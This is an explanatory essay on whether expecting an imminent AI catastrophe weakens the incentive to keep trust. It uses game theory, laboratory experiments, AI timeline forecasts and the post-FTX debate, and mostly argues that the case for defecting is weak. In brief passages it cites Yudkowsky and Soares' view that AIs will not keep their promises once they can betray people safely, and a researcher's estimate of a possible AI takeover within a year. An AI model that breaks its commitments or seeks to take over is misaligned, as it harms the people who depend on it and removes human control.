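# Endgame reasoning: does expecting an imminent catastrophe weaken the incentive to keep trust?

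## The argument that a short future makes trust worthless

Endgame reasoning is the argument that keeping trust is no longer worthwhile because the future is about to end. A fishmonger who sells spoiled fish on Monday will have fewer customers on Tuesday, so he has a self-interested reason to sell fresh fish. If Tuesday is never coming, he loses that reason. A person who expects the world to end within a few years can apply the same reasoning to lying, breaking agreements and raising money on false pretences, because the people who would have stopped believing them will be dead or their disbelief will no longer matter.

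Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly in trade, lending and price-fixing. It also comes up among people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them have short timelines, meaning they believe that AI able to transform or destroy the world will arrive within a few years. In an online debate after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, one participant claimed that short timelines make it less likely that anyone will catch a wrongdoer in time.

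Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. People keep trust because it pays later.
2. A catastrophe soon would remove the later payoff.
3. Deceiving or defecting pays now.
4. Nothing else holds people back.

So defecting is rational for someone who expects the catastrophe. Defecting here means taking a gain now by breaking an agreement, deceiving, or refusing to do one's part. An act is rational, in the narrow sense used here, if it best serves the person's aims given what they believe. Someone who wrongly expects the catastrophe therefore faces the same temptation as someone who is right, but has to live with the consequences afterwards.

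Premise 1 is hard to deny if it means only that later payoffs are one reason among several for keeping one's word. The argument also needs premise 4, the boldest of the four, which rules out conscience, habit, law and anything else that might stop a person with no later payoff to protect. Premises 2 and 3 depend on an unstated comparison between what a person gains by lying now and what they can expect to lose later. Suppose a lie gains a person 2 units now and would lose them 10 later. If a catastrophe has an even chance of wiping out the later loss, the expected loss is still 5, which is more than the gain. A catastrophe that is only probable reduces the expected later payoff without eliminating it, so the conclusion follows only if the reduction is large enough.

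### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the choice between keeping and breaking trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects held in separate cells, to whom a prosecutor makes the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

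Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing counts as defecting. Points can stand in for years of freedom, and the usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives your points first and the other player's second.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

You score higher by defecting whatever the other player does. If they cooperate, you get 5 points instead of 3, and if they defect, you get 1 instead of 0. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any four payoffs ranked in this order produce the dilemma. For the repeated version, game theorists usually also require the reward for mutual cooperation to be more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. Otherwise, the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting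 each other.

The points can stand for unselfish goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the danger of AI far more capable than people, that one can rewrite the story so that each player sees "I defect and you cooperate" as the most altruistic outcome, without changing the mathematics. Two charities, each sure that its own programme saves more lives, can be in a prisoner's dilemma over a shared list of donors. Endgame reasoning can therefore tempt people who want nothing for themselves, and a person who thinks the fate of the world depends on the outcome may assign a very large payoff to defecting.

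In a repeated game, players choose between cooperating and defecting in every round, so they can respond to a betrayal in the next one. Suppose your partner cooperates until you first defect and then defects for ever. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 today, a gain of 2, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Whether the betrayal is worth it depends on how many more rounds you expect. Game theorists express this as a continuation probability, the chance of another round, nicknamed the "shadow of the future" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). As the probability falls towards zero, the repeated game turns back into the single game in the table. Some people have used the idea to explain why villagers are more courteous than city-dwellers, and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

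Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can do better by switching strategy alone, however long the game lasts. A fixed and known number of rounds creates a separate problem, because players who reason backward from the last round (backward induction) may never start cooperating.

The table fits broken agreements better than lies, because both players move at once and neither has to believe anything. Cabral (2002), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives a better model for deceit. A buyer will pay 1 for a product that works and nothing for one that does not. Making a working product takes effort that the seller values at less than 1, and the buyer cannot check the product before paying. In a single sale, the seller does best to skip the effort. A buyer who foresees this offers nothing, so a trade that would have benefited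 both sides never takes place. If the two trade repeatedly, the buyer can pay full price until a product fails and then stop buying. The prospect of losing later sales can give the seller a reason to keep quality up. Endgame reasoning applies when the seller learns that there will be no later sales, which removes that reason.

### Trust, reputation and integrity

Scholars use the word "trust" in many ways. Dupont and Karpoff, in *A theory of social capital and trust*, complain that earlier economic research offers little coherence on what it means or how it affects outcomes. The sociologist Robbins (2016) proposes a narrow definition that suits this subject: trust is a belief about another person's trustworthiness on a particular matter, held while the outcome is still unknown. The particular matter is important because people may trust a laboratory's measurements but doubt its promises.

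In everyday use, reputation is what others believe about how you will act, based on what you have done. Cabral defines trust and reputation differently. He uses "trust" when people expect someone to *do* something because the parties will meet again and can punish a betrayal. He uses "reputation" when people believe someone to *be* something, and revise that belief as they see more of the person's conduct. A buyer may thus rely on a seller because the seller has too much to lose or because the seller is honest. As long as there are plenty of sales to come, both kinds of seller behave alike and the buyer has little way of telling them apart.

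Integrity is keeping one's word and telling the truth even when no future benefit depends on it. It belongs to the person who acts, while trust and reputation exist in other people's minds. A swindler may therefore have an excellent reputation, and a newcomer may have integrity but no reputation. This distinction matters in endgame reasoning because honest and merely prudent sellers start to behave differently as the end approaches. A good record from years when honesty was in a person's interest is weak evidence of what that person will do when it no longer is.

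Yudkowsky and Soares offer an evolutionary explanation of why people have integrity even though it sometimes does them more harm than good. Keeping promises helped our ancestors because they dealt with the same people over and over. A plain distaste for lying and cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at stake. If they are right, many people have a reluctance to lie and cheat that evolved because of later benefits but no longer depends on them, which would count against premise 4. Their account is a plausible reconstruction, but no experiment supports it. They also acknowledge that honour towards strangers and foreigners varies from culture to culture and has often failed where one side held far more power than the other.

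### Three kinds of ending

"The future is about to end" can mean several things, and they take away different parts of what keeps people honest.

One possibility is extinction, which would remove the partners who could retaliate, the public that could remember and the courts that could punish. It would also remove the deceiver, who must therefore use or enjoy the gain before the end. So extinction weakens premise 3 as well as reducing the later payoff, and the argument works only for gains that arrive quickly.

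In a transformation, the world survives but changes so much that old reputations no longer count. Advanced AI might, for instance, give a small group so much power that nobody outside it could hold its members to anything. The people whom the deceiver wronged would still be alive and remember it, but they could no longer do anything about it. If Anyone Builds It gives a historical parallel in the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares write that those powers were, from their own point of view, on the last round of the game. They also concede that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers in history rewarded even foreign supporters generously, so a power that can safely betray others won't necessarily do so. A transformation might even make old lies more likely to be punished,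 if the new world had far better records than the present one.

The most familiar ending is an exit, in which one party leaves while the others remain. People retire, change jobs or move away, and firms go bankrupt. Only the leaver's future shortens. The others can remember a betrayal and punish whoever shares the leaver's name, such as an employer, a profession or a cause. The leaver may also return under a new name. Cabral describes a seller who builds a reputation, sells a worthless product at a high price, quits the market and reappears in the next period as somebody else. If new names cost nothing, buyers expect this and refuse to pay a good price to any seller, including honest newcomers. Trust becomes possible again if starting over is expensive enough, for example because buyers believe only sellers who have first spent heavily on advertising.

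People easily confuse the three because each shortens somebody's future, but evidence about one does not apply to another without further argument. An official who cuts corners in the last month before retirement still has neighbours, a pension and perhaps a successor who will read the files, whereas nobody has any of these after an extinction.

### Whose trust is at stake

The argument matters most for AI safety actors, meaning people and organisations that act on concern about AI catastrophe, such as researchers, funders, campaign groups, AI companies and governments. They are more likely than most to accept premise 2, and much of their work works only if others believe them.

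Groups that warn of an AI catastrophe need the public to believe them. Economists call something an experience good when buyers can judge its quality only after buying it. A warning of catastrophe is an extreme case, because the public has to act on it before anyone can know whether it was sound. Even afterwards, the outcome is weak evidence. A group that correctly puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten will see no disaster nine times in ten, and many people will then think it cried wolf. Cabral describes the same difficulty in markets. A good product sometimes breaks, so buyers who boycotted a seller forever after one failure would drive every seller out, while buyers who never punished a failure would invite cheating. Trust may be possible only if honest sellers sometimes lose some of it. Exaggerated warnings about AI are similarly hard to detect, and honesty does not fully protect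 the groups that issue warnings.

Researchers also need colleagues to believe their results. Other scientists can repeat an experiment, but that takes months, and they build on the result in the meantime. Funders rely on reports of work they paid for in much the same way. A researcher who expects transformative AI in two years, and believes a dramatic finding would move governments today, might think any correction would come too late to matter.

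They also need rivals to believe their promises. Two AI companies that would each slow down if the other did face the game in the table. Racing ahead while the other waits earns 5, waiting while the other races ahead earns 0, and if both race, each earns 1. Two governments can face the same game. A promise to slow down stops working as soon as the rival stops believing it, whereas a false warning can influence the public before anyone checks it.

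Each premise needs a different test. The first step, for premise 2, is to calculate how much of the later payoff a given chance of catastrophe removes, and how much difference it makes when everyone knows the date. What people have done near an end, real or believed, tests premises 1 and 4 together, because anyone who stays honest with nothing left to gain must have some other reason. Premise 3 is hardest to defend where the catastrophe is avoidable and those who want to avert it need allies. The conduct of researchers, funders and campaigners is a check on the conclusion itself. Promises that fall due only at the end test premise 2 again, where a later payoff is hardest to find. Premise 4 is then tested twice more, first against outside arrangements that might bind people who have no long future together, and then against rules and character.

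## How the expected length of the future sets the price of betrayal

If your partner defects forever once betrayed, then with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, you gain 2 points now by betraying them and lose 2 in every later round. Betrayal therefore raises your expected total only if you expect less than one more round after this one.

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Game theorists call the four T (the temptation to defect, here 5), R (the reward when both cooperate, 3), P (the punishment when both defect, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Write δ for the continuation probability. The chance of a second round is δ, the chance of a third is δ², and so on, so the expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). A betrayal gains T − R once and loses R − P in each later round. Cooperation holds if the expected losses are at least as large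 as the gain:

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Rearranging gives the usual form of the condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If your partner forgives after a while, the threshold is generally higher, because you lose less by betraying them. The threshold stays the same however long the game has already lasted. If the chance of another round is always 0.7, a player in the twentieth round can expect as many further rounds as a player in the first.

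An expected catastrophe affects the condition by raising the hazard, the chance per round that the dealings end. Some hazard exists anyway, because people move away and firms close. If two partners deal monthly and have a 2% chance each month of parting for such reasons, their dealings will last 50 months on average. Adding a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe cuts that average to about 34 months, but the continuation probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, still far above 0.5.

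The condition can hold under much gloomier beliefs too, if the partners meet often. If someone sees a 99% chance that the world will end within two years, with the same hazard every month, their chance of surviving any one month is about 0.83, which is still high enough to sustain cooperation with a monthly partner. With a partner they deal with once a year, the continuation probability is 0.1 and cooperation fails. For yearly partners, the continuation probability is at the 0.5 threshold when the two-year chance of catastrophe is 75%.

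However, the prisoner's dilemma understates the danger of a very large one-time gain from betrayal. The usual requirement that mutual cooperation beat taking turns at betrayal keeps T below 6 here, and so keeps the threshold below 0.6. A fraud that brings in several years' income at once exceeds that limit.

### The remaining-months rule

A simpler model of trust allows for large gains from betrayal. Suppose that being trusted brings a person a benefit worth r a month. This can be anything the person is able to weigh against the gain from betrayal, such as a salary, donations, or the influence that comes from having their warnings believed. Betrayal brings a one-time gain, after which nobody trusts the person again. They stay trustworthy as long as that gain is smaller than r times the number of months they expect to have left.

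Someone with 240 months of working life ahead will thus refuse to betray trust for any gain below 240r. Suppose they come to believe there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe at month 24. Their expected working life falls to about 197 months (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 240), so the gain needed to tempt them falls to about 197r. The table shows this threshold for other probabilities, with r set at $5,000 to give a sense of scale.

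| Chance of catastrophe at month 24 | Expected months left | Price of betrayal if r is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | $1,200,000 |
| 20% | 197 | $984,000 |
| 50% | 132 | $660,000 |
| 90% | 46 | $228,000 |
| 99% | 26 | $131,000 |

The belief changes what the person does only if the gain from betrayal is worth more than the trust they now expect to lose but less than the trust they expected to lose before. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a gain worth 210 months of trust becomes tempting, but one worth 150 months is still too small. A gain worth 20 months is too small even for someone certain of the catastrophe, because they would still lose 24 months of trust.

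The date of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. A 90% chance of catastrophe at month 120 leaves 132 expected months, the same as a 50% chance at month 24. The price of betrayal falls by three-quarters only if the person puts the chance of catastrophe at month 24 above 83%. If the date is month 120, even certainty only halves the price. Endgame reasoning therefore has a large effect only on people who think catastrophe is both nearly certain and close.

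These figures treat a dollar in twenty years as equal to a dollar today. Most people discount later payoffs, which further weakens the catastrophe's effect on the price of betrayal, because the months it destroys already counted for little. A catastrophe that is certain to come at month 24 leaves 10% of the original price without discounting, and about 24% for someone who discounts by 1% a month.

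The rule also holds r constant. If the work that trust makes possible becomes more valuable as the danger approaches, r rises, and what a betrayer stands to lose may not fall.

### What current forecasts put into the rule

The rule uses the probability of a catastrophe, but most published forecasts predict when AI will reach some level of ability. These forecasts still indicate how soon a believer might expect a catastrophe.

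The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest AI timelines. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

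Forecasts changed a lot in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They revised their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

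Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on grading such predictions, compares the AI Futures Project with a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In a survey from April and May 2026, published in June, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The survey used a demanding definition that required AI to outperform an expert in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Lee's third example, the *State of AI Report 2026*, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody could use the prediction as an input.

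The November update is newer than the panel's survey, and panels of this kind may tend to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But accuracy over 18 months is only modest evidence about a date 24 years away.

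Evidence from inside companies supports longer timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. By his account, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts implied. He and Todd may both be right, since AI could beat expectations on tests and still struggle with messy work.

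Even the shortest of these timelines does not by itself give a high probability of catastrophe. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Suppose someone accepts Legg's figure and also thinks that AGI arriving by then would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, a number chosen only for illustration. Their chance of catastrophe within roughly two years is about 20%, and the price of betrayal is back at 197r. Reaching 90% would take about 95% confidence that AGI will arrive within that period and 95% confidence that it will then cause a catastrophe.

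Some well-informed people take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe within about a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control over its future during 2027. He also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer than expected. Sacrificing one's reputation because of a forecast is such a plan, since it is much easier to revise a forecast than to win back trust. The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times between April and November 2026.

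### Getting caught before the end

So far the rule has assumed that everyone learns of a betrayal at once. But someone who commits fraud hopes to hide it, and if a catastrophe is near, the world might end before anyone looks.

This argument surfaced after the collapse of FTX, in an online debate among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The founder of FTX had been one of the movement's best-known donors, and its members were asking how far their own ideas were to blame. The commenter who thought that short timelines make getting caught less likely reasoned that the world might end in 20 to 30 years, and expected the chance of getting caught to shrink further as AGI drew nearer. The commenter was attacking classical utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, and wanted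 the movement to state plainly that it rejects lying and lawbreaking. In the same week, a forum post titled *EA should consider explicitly rejecting pure classical total utilitarianism* (freedomandutility, 2022) made the related argument that if extinction is likely within 20 to 30 years, the long-run harms of breaking moral rules have little time to build up. The post also warned that people on the fringes of a large movement would steal in order to give the money away.

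Suppose a fraud has a 3% chance of being discovered each month, or about 31% a year. The chance of exposure is then about 52% within 24 months (1 − 0.97²⁴) and over 99.9% within 240 months. An end in 20 to 30 years, the horizon the commenter named, gives the fraudster almost no protection, so the claim about getting caught fails at that horizon.

The argument is stronger for frauds that are very well hidden. If the monthly chance of discovery is only 0.1%, the fraud has about a 21% chance of being exposed within 20 years and a 38% chance within 40, so an end at year 20 would spare the fraudster a real risk. Another participant in the debate accepted that fraud might sometimes be justified in principle, but only where the chance of detection was something like one in a million. To keep the risk that low for just two years, the monthly chance would have to be about four in a hundred million.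 People planning a fraud cannot know that their odds are so good.

Delayed discovery also changes the remaining-months rule, because a betrayer keeps earning r until somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 3% a month, a person with 240 months ahead expects to lose about 208 months of trust instead of 240. A 20% chance of catastrophe at month 24 lowers the expected loss to 168 months. For someone 99% sure of the catastrophe, the expected loss is 9 months, compared with 26 under the simple rule. Delayed discovery therefore makes endgame reasoning considerably more tempting for the few people who are almost certain of an end within two years, and changes much less for anyone else.

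### Tests of the condition in the laboratory

The condition describes what a calculating person would do. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying them to play games with a known chance of ending.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 UCLA students play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously. No pair met in more than one game. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three-quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, students knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Comparing the two kinds of session separates the effect of a possible next round from the effect of playing more rounds.

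Once students had played a few games, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and about 38% when it was three-quarters. They also cooperated more when a die roll decided whether play continued than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. The table compares the four-round games with those where the chance of another round was three-quarters.

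| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, ¾ chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the last round of games fixed at four rounds, students cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Even in the first round, they cooperated less than in games with the same expected length but no known end. Knowing when the game would end evidently reduced cooperation more than a short future alone would have.

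Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. In the first, T was 100, R 65 and P 35, so the condition requires a continuation probability of at least 0.54. The second raised R to 75 and P to 45, which lowers the minimum to 0.45. At a continuation probability of one half, cooperation should therefore be sustainable only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set and 3% with the first. This is good evidence that people weigh present against future payoffs, as the condition describes. But 19% is low given that cooperation could have been sustained, and even at a continuation probability of three-quarters, both players cooperated in about a quarter of rounds at most.

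One of Dal Bó's side results bears on how people behave when their expected future together shortens. Some groups played the single-round games first and moved up to longer ones, while others started with the longest expected games and moved down. When the chance of another round was one half, students coming down from longer games cooperated 38% of the time, compared with 15% for students moving up. The students coming down had got used to cooperating, and Dal Bó suggests that earlier play tells people what to expect from one another. If so, groups with a long habit of trust may keep it for a while after their future shortens, at least over an hour in a laboratory where a single betrayal was worth about 12 to 18 cents.

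Human partners complicate such tests, because a player may defect out of fear that the other is about to. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, avoided this problem by having each participant play 24 games against a computer. Participants knew that the computer would cooperate until they first defected, then defect for ever. The payoffs (T 120, R 75, P 30) give a threshold continuation probability of exactly 0.5. Participants saw the probability for each game, so their best policy was to always cooperate if it was above 0.5 and always defect if it was below.

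Almost nobody did this throughout. Only 2 of 100 students in California, 1 of 149 online workers, and 3 of a further 101 students, who mostly played longer games, played perfectly. On average, cooperation still rose with the chance of another round, as predicted. In the first group of students, 10% cooperated in the opening round when that chance was 0.1, and 76% did when it was 0.7. The rise was gradual, with no sharp switch at one half, and at 0.4 more than half of the participants in the first two groups cooperated although it was not in their interest. People facing a very short future were more cooperative than the condition predicts, even towards a machine that could not benefit.

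"End-timing", as Duffy and colleagues call it, was their other main finding, and they had not expected it. Many participants began a game by cooperating and then defected in what they seem to have guessed was the last round. Only 22% of the first students, 31% of the online workers and 25% of the later students never switched from cooperating to defecting during a game. Some of the switching was probably error, since more than half of the participants also went back to cooperating after a defection, when the computer had already stopped cooperating for good. But error does not explain all of it, because some participants who rarely made that mistake still tried to time the end, and the share of games in which the first students did so rose from 10% in the first half of the session to 14% in the second.

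Their guesses had no basis, because the chance of another round never changed within a game. A long-running game was no more likely to end soon than a new one. Duffy and colleagues compare the guesses to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. A person who expects a catastrophe on a particular date makes the same mistake if the risk is constant, though evidence that the risk had risen would be a sound reason to act differently.

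End-timing also lost points on average. At a continuation probability of 0.7, a participant who defected gained 45 points immediately but lost 45 in each later round. With an average of 2.3 later rounds to come, the expected net loss was about 60 points. At 0.85, the highest probability in the study, it was about 210. A few participants in the shorter games made lucky guesses and earned more than the best policy would have earned them, but nobody did in the longer games.

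## How a known last round undoes cooperation, and how doubt restores it

The students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated less when they knew which round would be the last, but backward induction predicts that two rational players with this knowledge will not cooperate at all, however many rounds there are.

### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 10, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 9. Since each will face defection in round 10 whatever they do now, cooperating gains nothing, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round, so each player scores 10 points instead of the 30 they could have had by cooperating throughout.

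Backward induction gives the same result for a thousand rounds, only in more steps. The remaining-months rule assumes that other people will keep trusting a person until that person betrays them. Backward induction casts doubt on this, because the others can see the end coming too. If everyone were certain that the world would end on a known date in 2060, the argument would rule out trust between selfish partners today. It would also rule out trust between selfish colleagues who know each other's retirement dates, which suggests that its assumptions rarely hold.

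Those assumptions are demanding. There must be a fixed last round, and both players must know which it is. Each must also know that the other knows, because otherwise I can't be sure that my partner will defect in round 10 whatever I do in round 9. To predict my partner's move in round 9, I must know that my partner knows that I know. Each earlier round adds another link to this chain, so a ten-round game needs about ten links, and a partnership that deals monthly for 20 years needs about 240. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if the chain continues without end. The players' motives must be common knowledge too, since the argument fails if I suspect that my partner would cooperate in the last round anyway.

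Whether cooperation can survive a known last round also depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only stable outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better by switching alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that cooperation may survive a fixed end if the single game has several stable outcomes. Players can then agree to choose a better one in the last round if both have cooperated until then, and a worse one otherwise.

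### A small chance of a partner who reciprocates

By the early 1980s, experiments on the prisoner's dilemma had contradicted the theory, because players who knew which round was last often cooperated for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about the other player's character is enough to make such cooperation rational.

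Kreps and colleagues call the players Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small chance q that Row can only play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Otherwise, Row is an ordinary player who wants points. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Betraying a cooperator earns a, which is more than 1, and being betrayed earns b, which is negative. On this scale, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a = 2 and b = −0.5.

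An ordinary Row can pass for a reciprocator until it makes a move that a reciprocator would not make. Everyone then knows that Row is ordinary, so by backward induction both players earn nothing for the rest of the game. Betraying a cooperative Column therefore earns Row at most a in total.

We can bound Row's payoff from keeping up the imitation by first bounding Column's. Suppose n rounds remain and Column has been cooperating. Column could keep cooperating until Row defects, then defect in every later round. This earns Column n points if Row is a reciprocator and, at worst, a single betrayal's payoff of b if Row is not. Column can therefore count on an average of at least qn + b. If Column defected in the previous round, the minimum is q(n − 1) + 2b. By copying Column's moves one round late, Row always finishes within a − b points of Column, so Row can count on an average of at least q(n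 − 1) + 3b − a in either case.

Now compare Row's two options with n rounds to go. Betrayal yields at most a. Continued imitation yields at worst b in this round, if Column happens to defect, and then at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a over the remaining rounds. Imitation is certainly better if

b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a

which rearranges to

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 10%, Row is certain to reciprocate as long as more than 72 rounds remain. This threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row reciprocates for at least the first 928. If Column's suspicion, q, is only 1%, the threshold rises to 702 rounds.

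These numbers exaggerate how early cooperation breaks down because, as Kreps and colleagues say, the bounds are loose. Even if Column is certain that Row is a reciprocator, the formula leaves nine rounds in which cooperation isn't guaranteed, although a rational Column would defect only in the last round.

Cooperation can last until near the end even when Column knows that Row is an ordinary player and not a reciprocator. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Column knows this, but Row is not sure that Column does. Row plays tit for tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because both do better that way. In their next case, Row knows that Column knows, but Column is not sure that Row does, and cooperation again lasts until near the end. One could keep adding layers of doubt, and only full common knowledge that Row is ordinary brings back defection from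 the start.

But the result depends on the kind of doubt. In a second model, each player suspects that the other might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then possible but not guaranteed, since each side has to expect it of the other. If only one side has the suspicion, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin show more generally that, depending on which oddity the players suspect in each other, a tiny doubt can support almost any outcome that is better for both than the worst the other could force on them. So theory alone doesn't show that doubt will produce trust. The doubt has to be about whether the partner might return good for good, and bad for bad, even when doing so no longer benefits them. A partner who has integrity and is willing to stop cooperating with cheats comes close to this description.

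### Doubt about the date

Players may also be unsure which round is the last. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that an "exponentially small departure" from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. A discussion-paper version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, specifies this departure. The players always know the number of rounds to within one. Almost always they know it exactly, know that the other knows it, and so on, to a depth that is a small fraction of the number of rounds. If that fraction were 1% in a game of 1,000 rounds, the chain of "I know that you know" would be ten links long, while backward induction would need about a thousand.

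Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) models two partners who each know privately when they will leave. The partnership ends when the first one goes. Each month, both choose whether to work. Suppose working takes 1 from the worker and gives the other partner 3. Someone who knows that next month is her last still works this month, because her partner probably expects to stay longer and will work next month only if she works now. She then shirks in her last month. With these numbers, cooperation holds if the partnership has at least a one-in-three chance of lasting another month, the same condition as if neither partner knew anything about when either would leave. If both leaving dates become public, cooperation collapses from the first month.

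Salmi also considers a catastrophe that would hit both partners at once, by allowing some chance that their leaving dates are the same. With the payoffs above, the simple strategy fails once that chance reaches one half, because each partner then suspects that the other is also about to stop. A more complicated strategy, in which the partners begin to shirk at random as their own dates approach, can still preserve nearly all the benefits of a long partnership for any chance short of certainty, provided the hazard is low enough. Salmi concludes that organisations facing upheaval may do better to inform staff privately than to make an announcement.

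These proofs show that cooperation can happen, and *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) provides some evidence on whether people do cooperate. In the experiment, one partner received the true number of rounds as a signal and the other received a number five lower, so a player whose signal was 10 knew that the game would end after either 10 or 15 rounds. Both constant defection and cooperation until the second-last round were stable outcomes. Many players cooperated beyond the round in their own signal.

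### What players do when they know the last round

When everyone knows which round is last, players usually start out cooperating and stop near the end. Economists have disagreed about whether players stop cooperating earlier or later as they gain experience. In Selten and Stoecker's 1986 experiment, people played 25 ten-round games, each with a new partner. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last, as if they were slowly discovering backward induction. In Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the average round of first defection instead rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over twenty ten-round games.

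Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues. Some of their participants had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat, others had a chance of one in a thousand, and others faced only human partners. A further group, the strangers, met a new person in each of 200 rounds and so could not build a reputation. According to the summary by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation was highest among those most likely to meet the computer and lowest among the strangers, as the theory predicts. Yet some of the strangers kept cooperating. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are "altruistic types", so a player who suspects a partner of being one is often right.

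*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) explains why the earlier findings conflict. It reanalyses the raw data from five experiments with 340 participants, including a session of 14 people from Andreoni and Miller. Beginners play haphazardly, defecting early and then going back to cooperation. With practice they settle on threshold strategies, which means cooperating as long as the partner does until some chosen round and defecting from then on. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. Learning this pushes the average first defection later, since fewer games collapse at the start. But once players have settled on a threshold, they also learn to defect before their partner does, which pushes the first defection earlier. For example, the best answer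 to a partner who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. Andreoni and Miller measured the two effects together, and in their experiment the first was larger.

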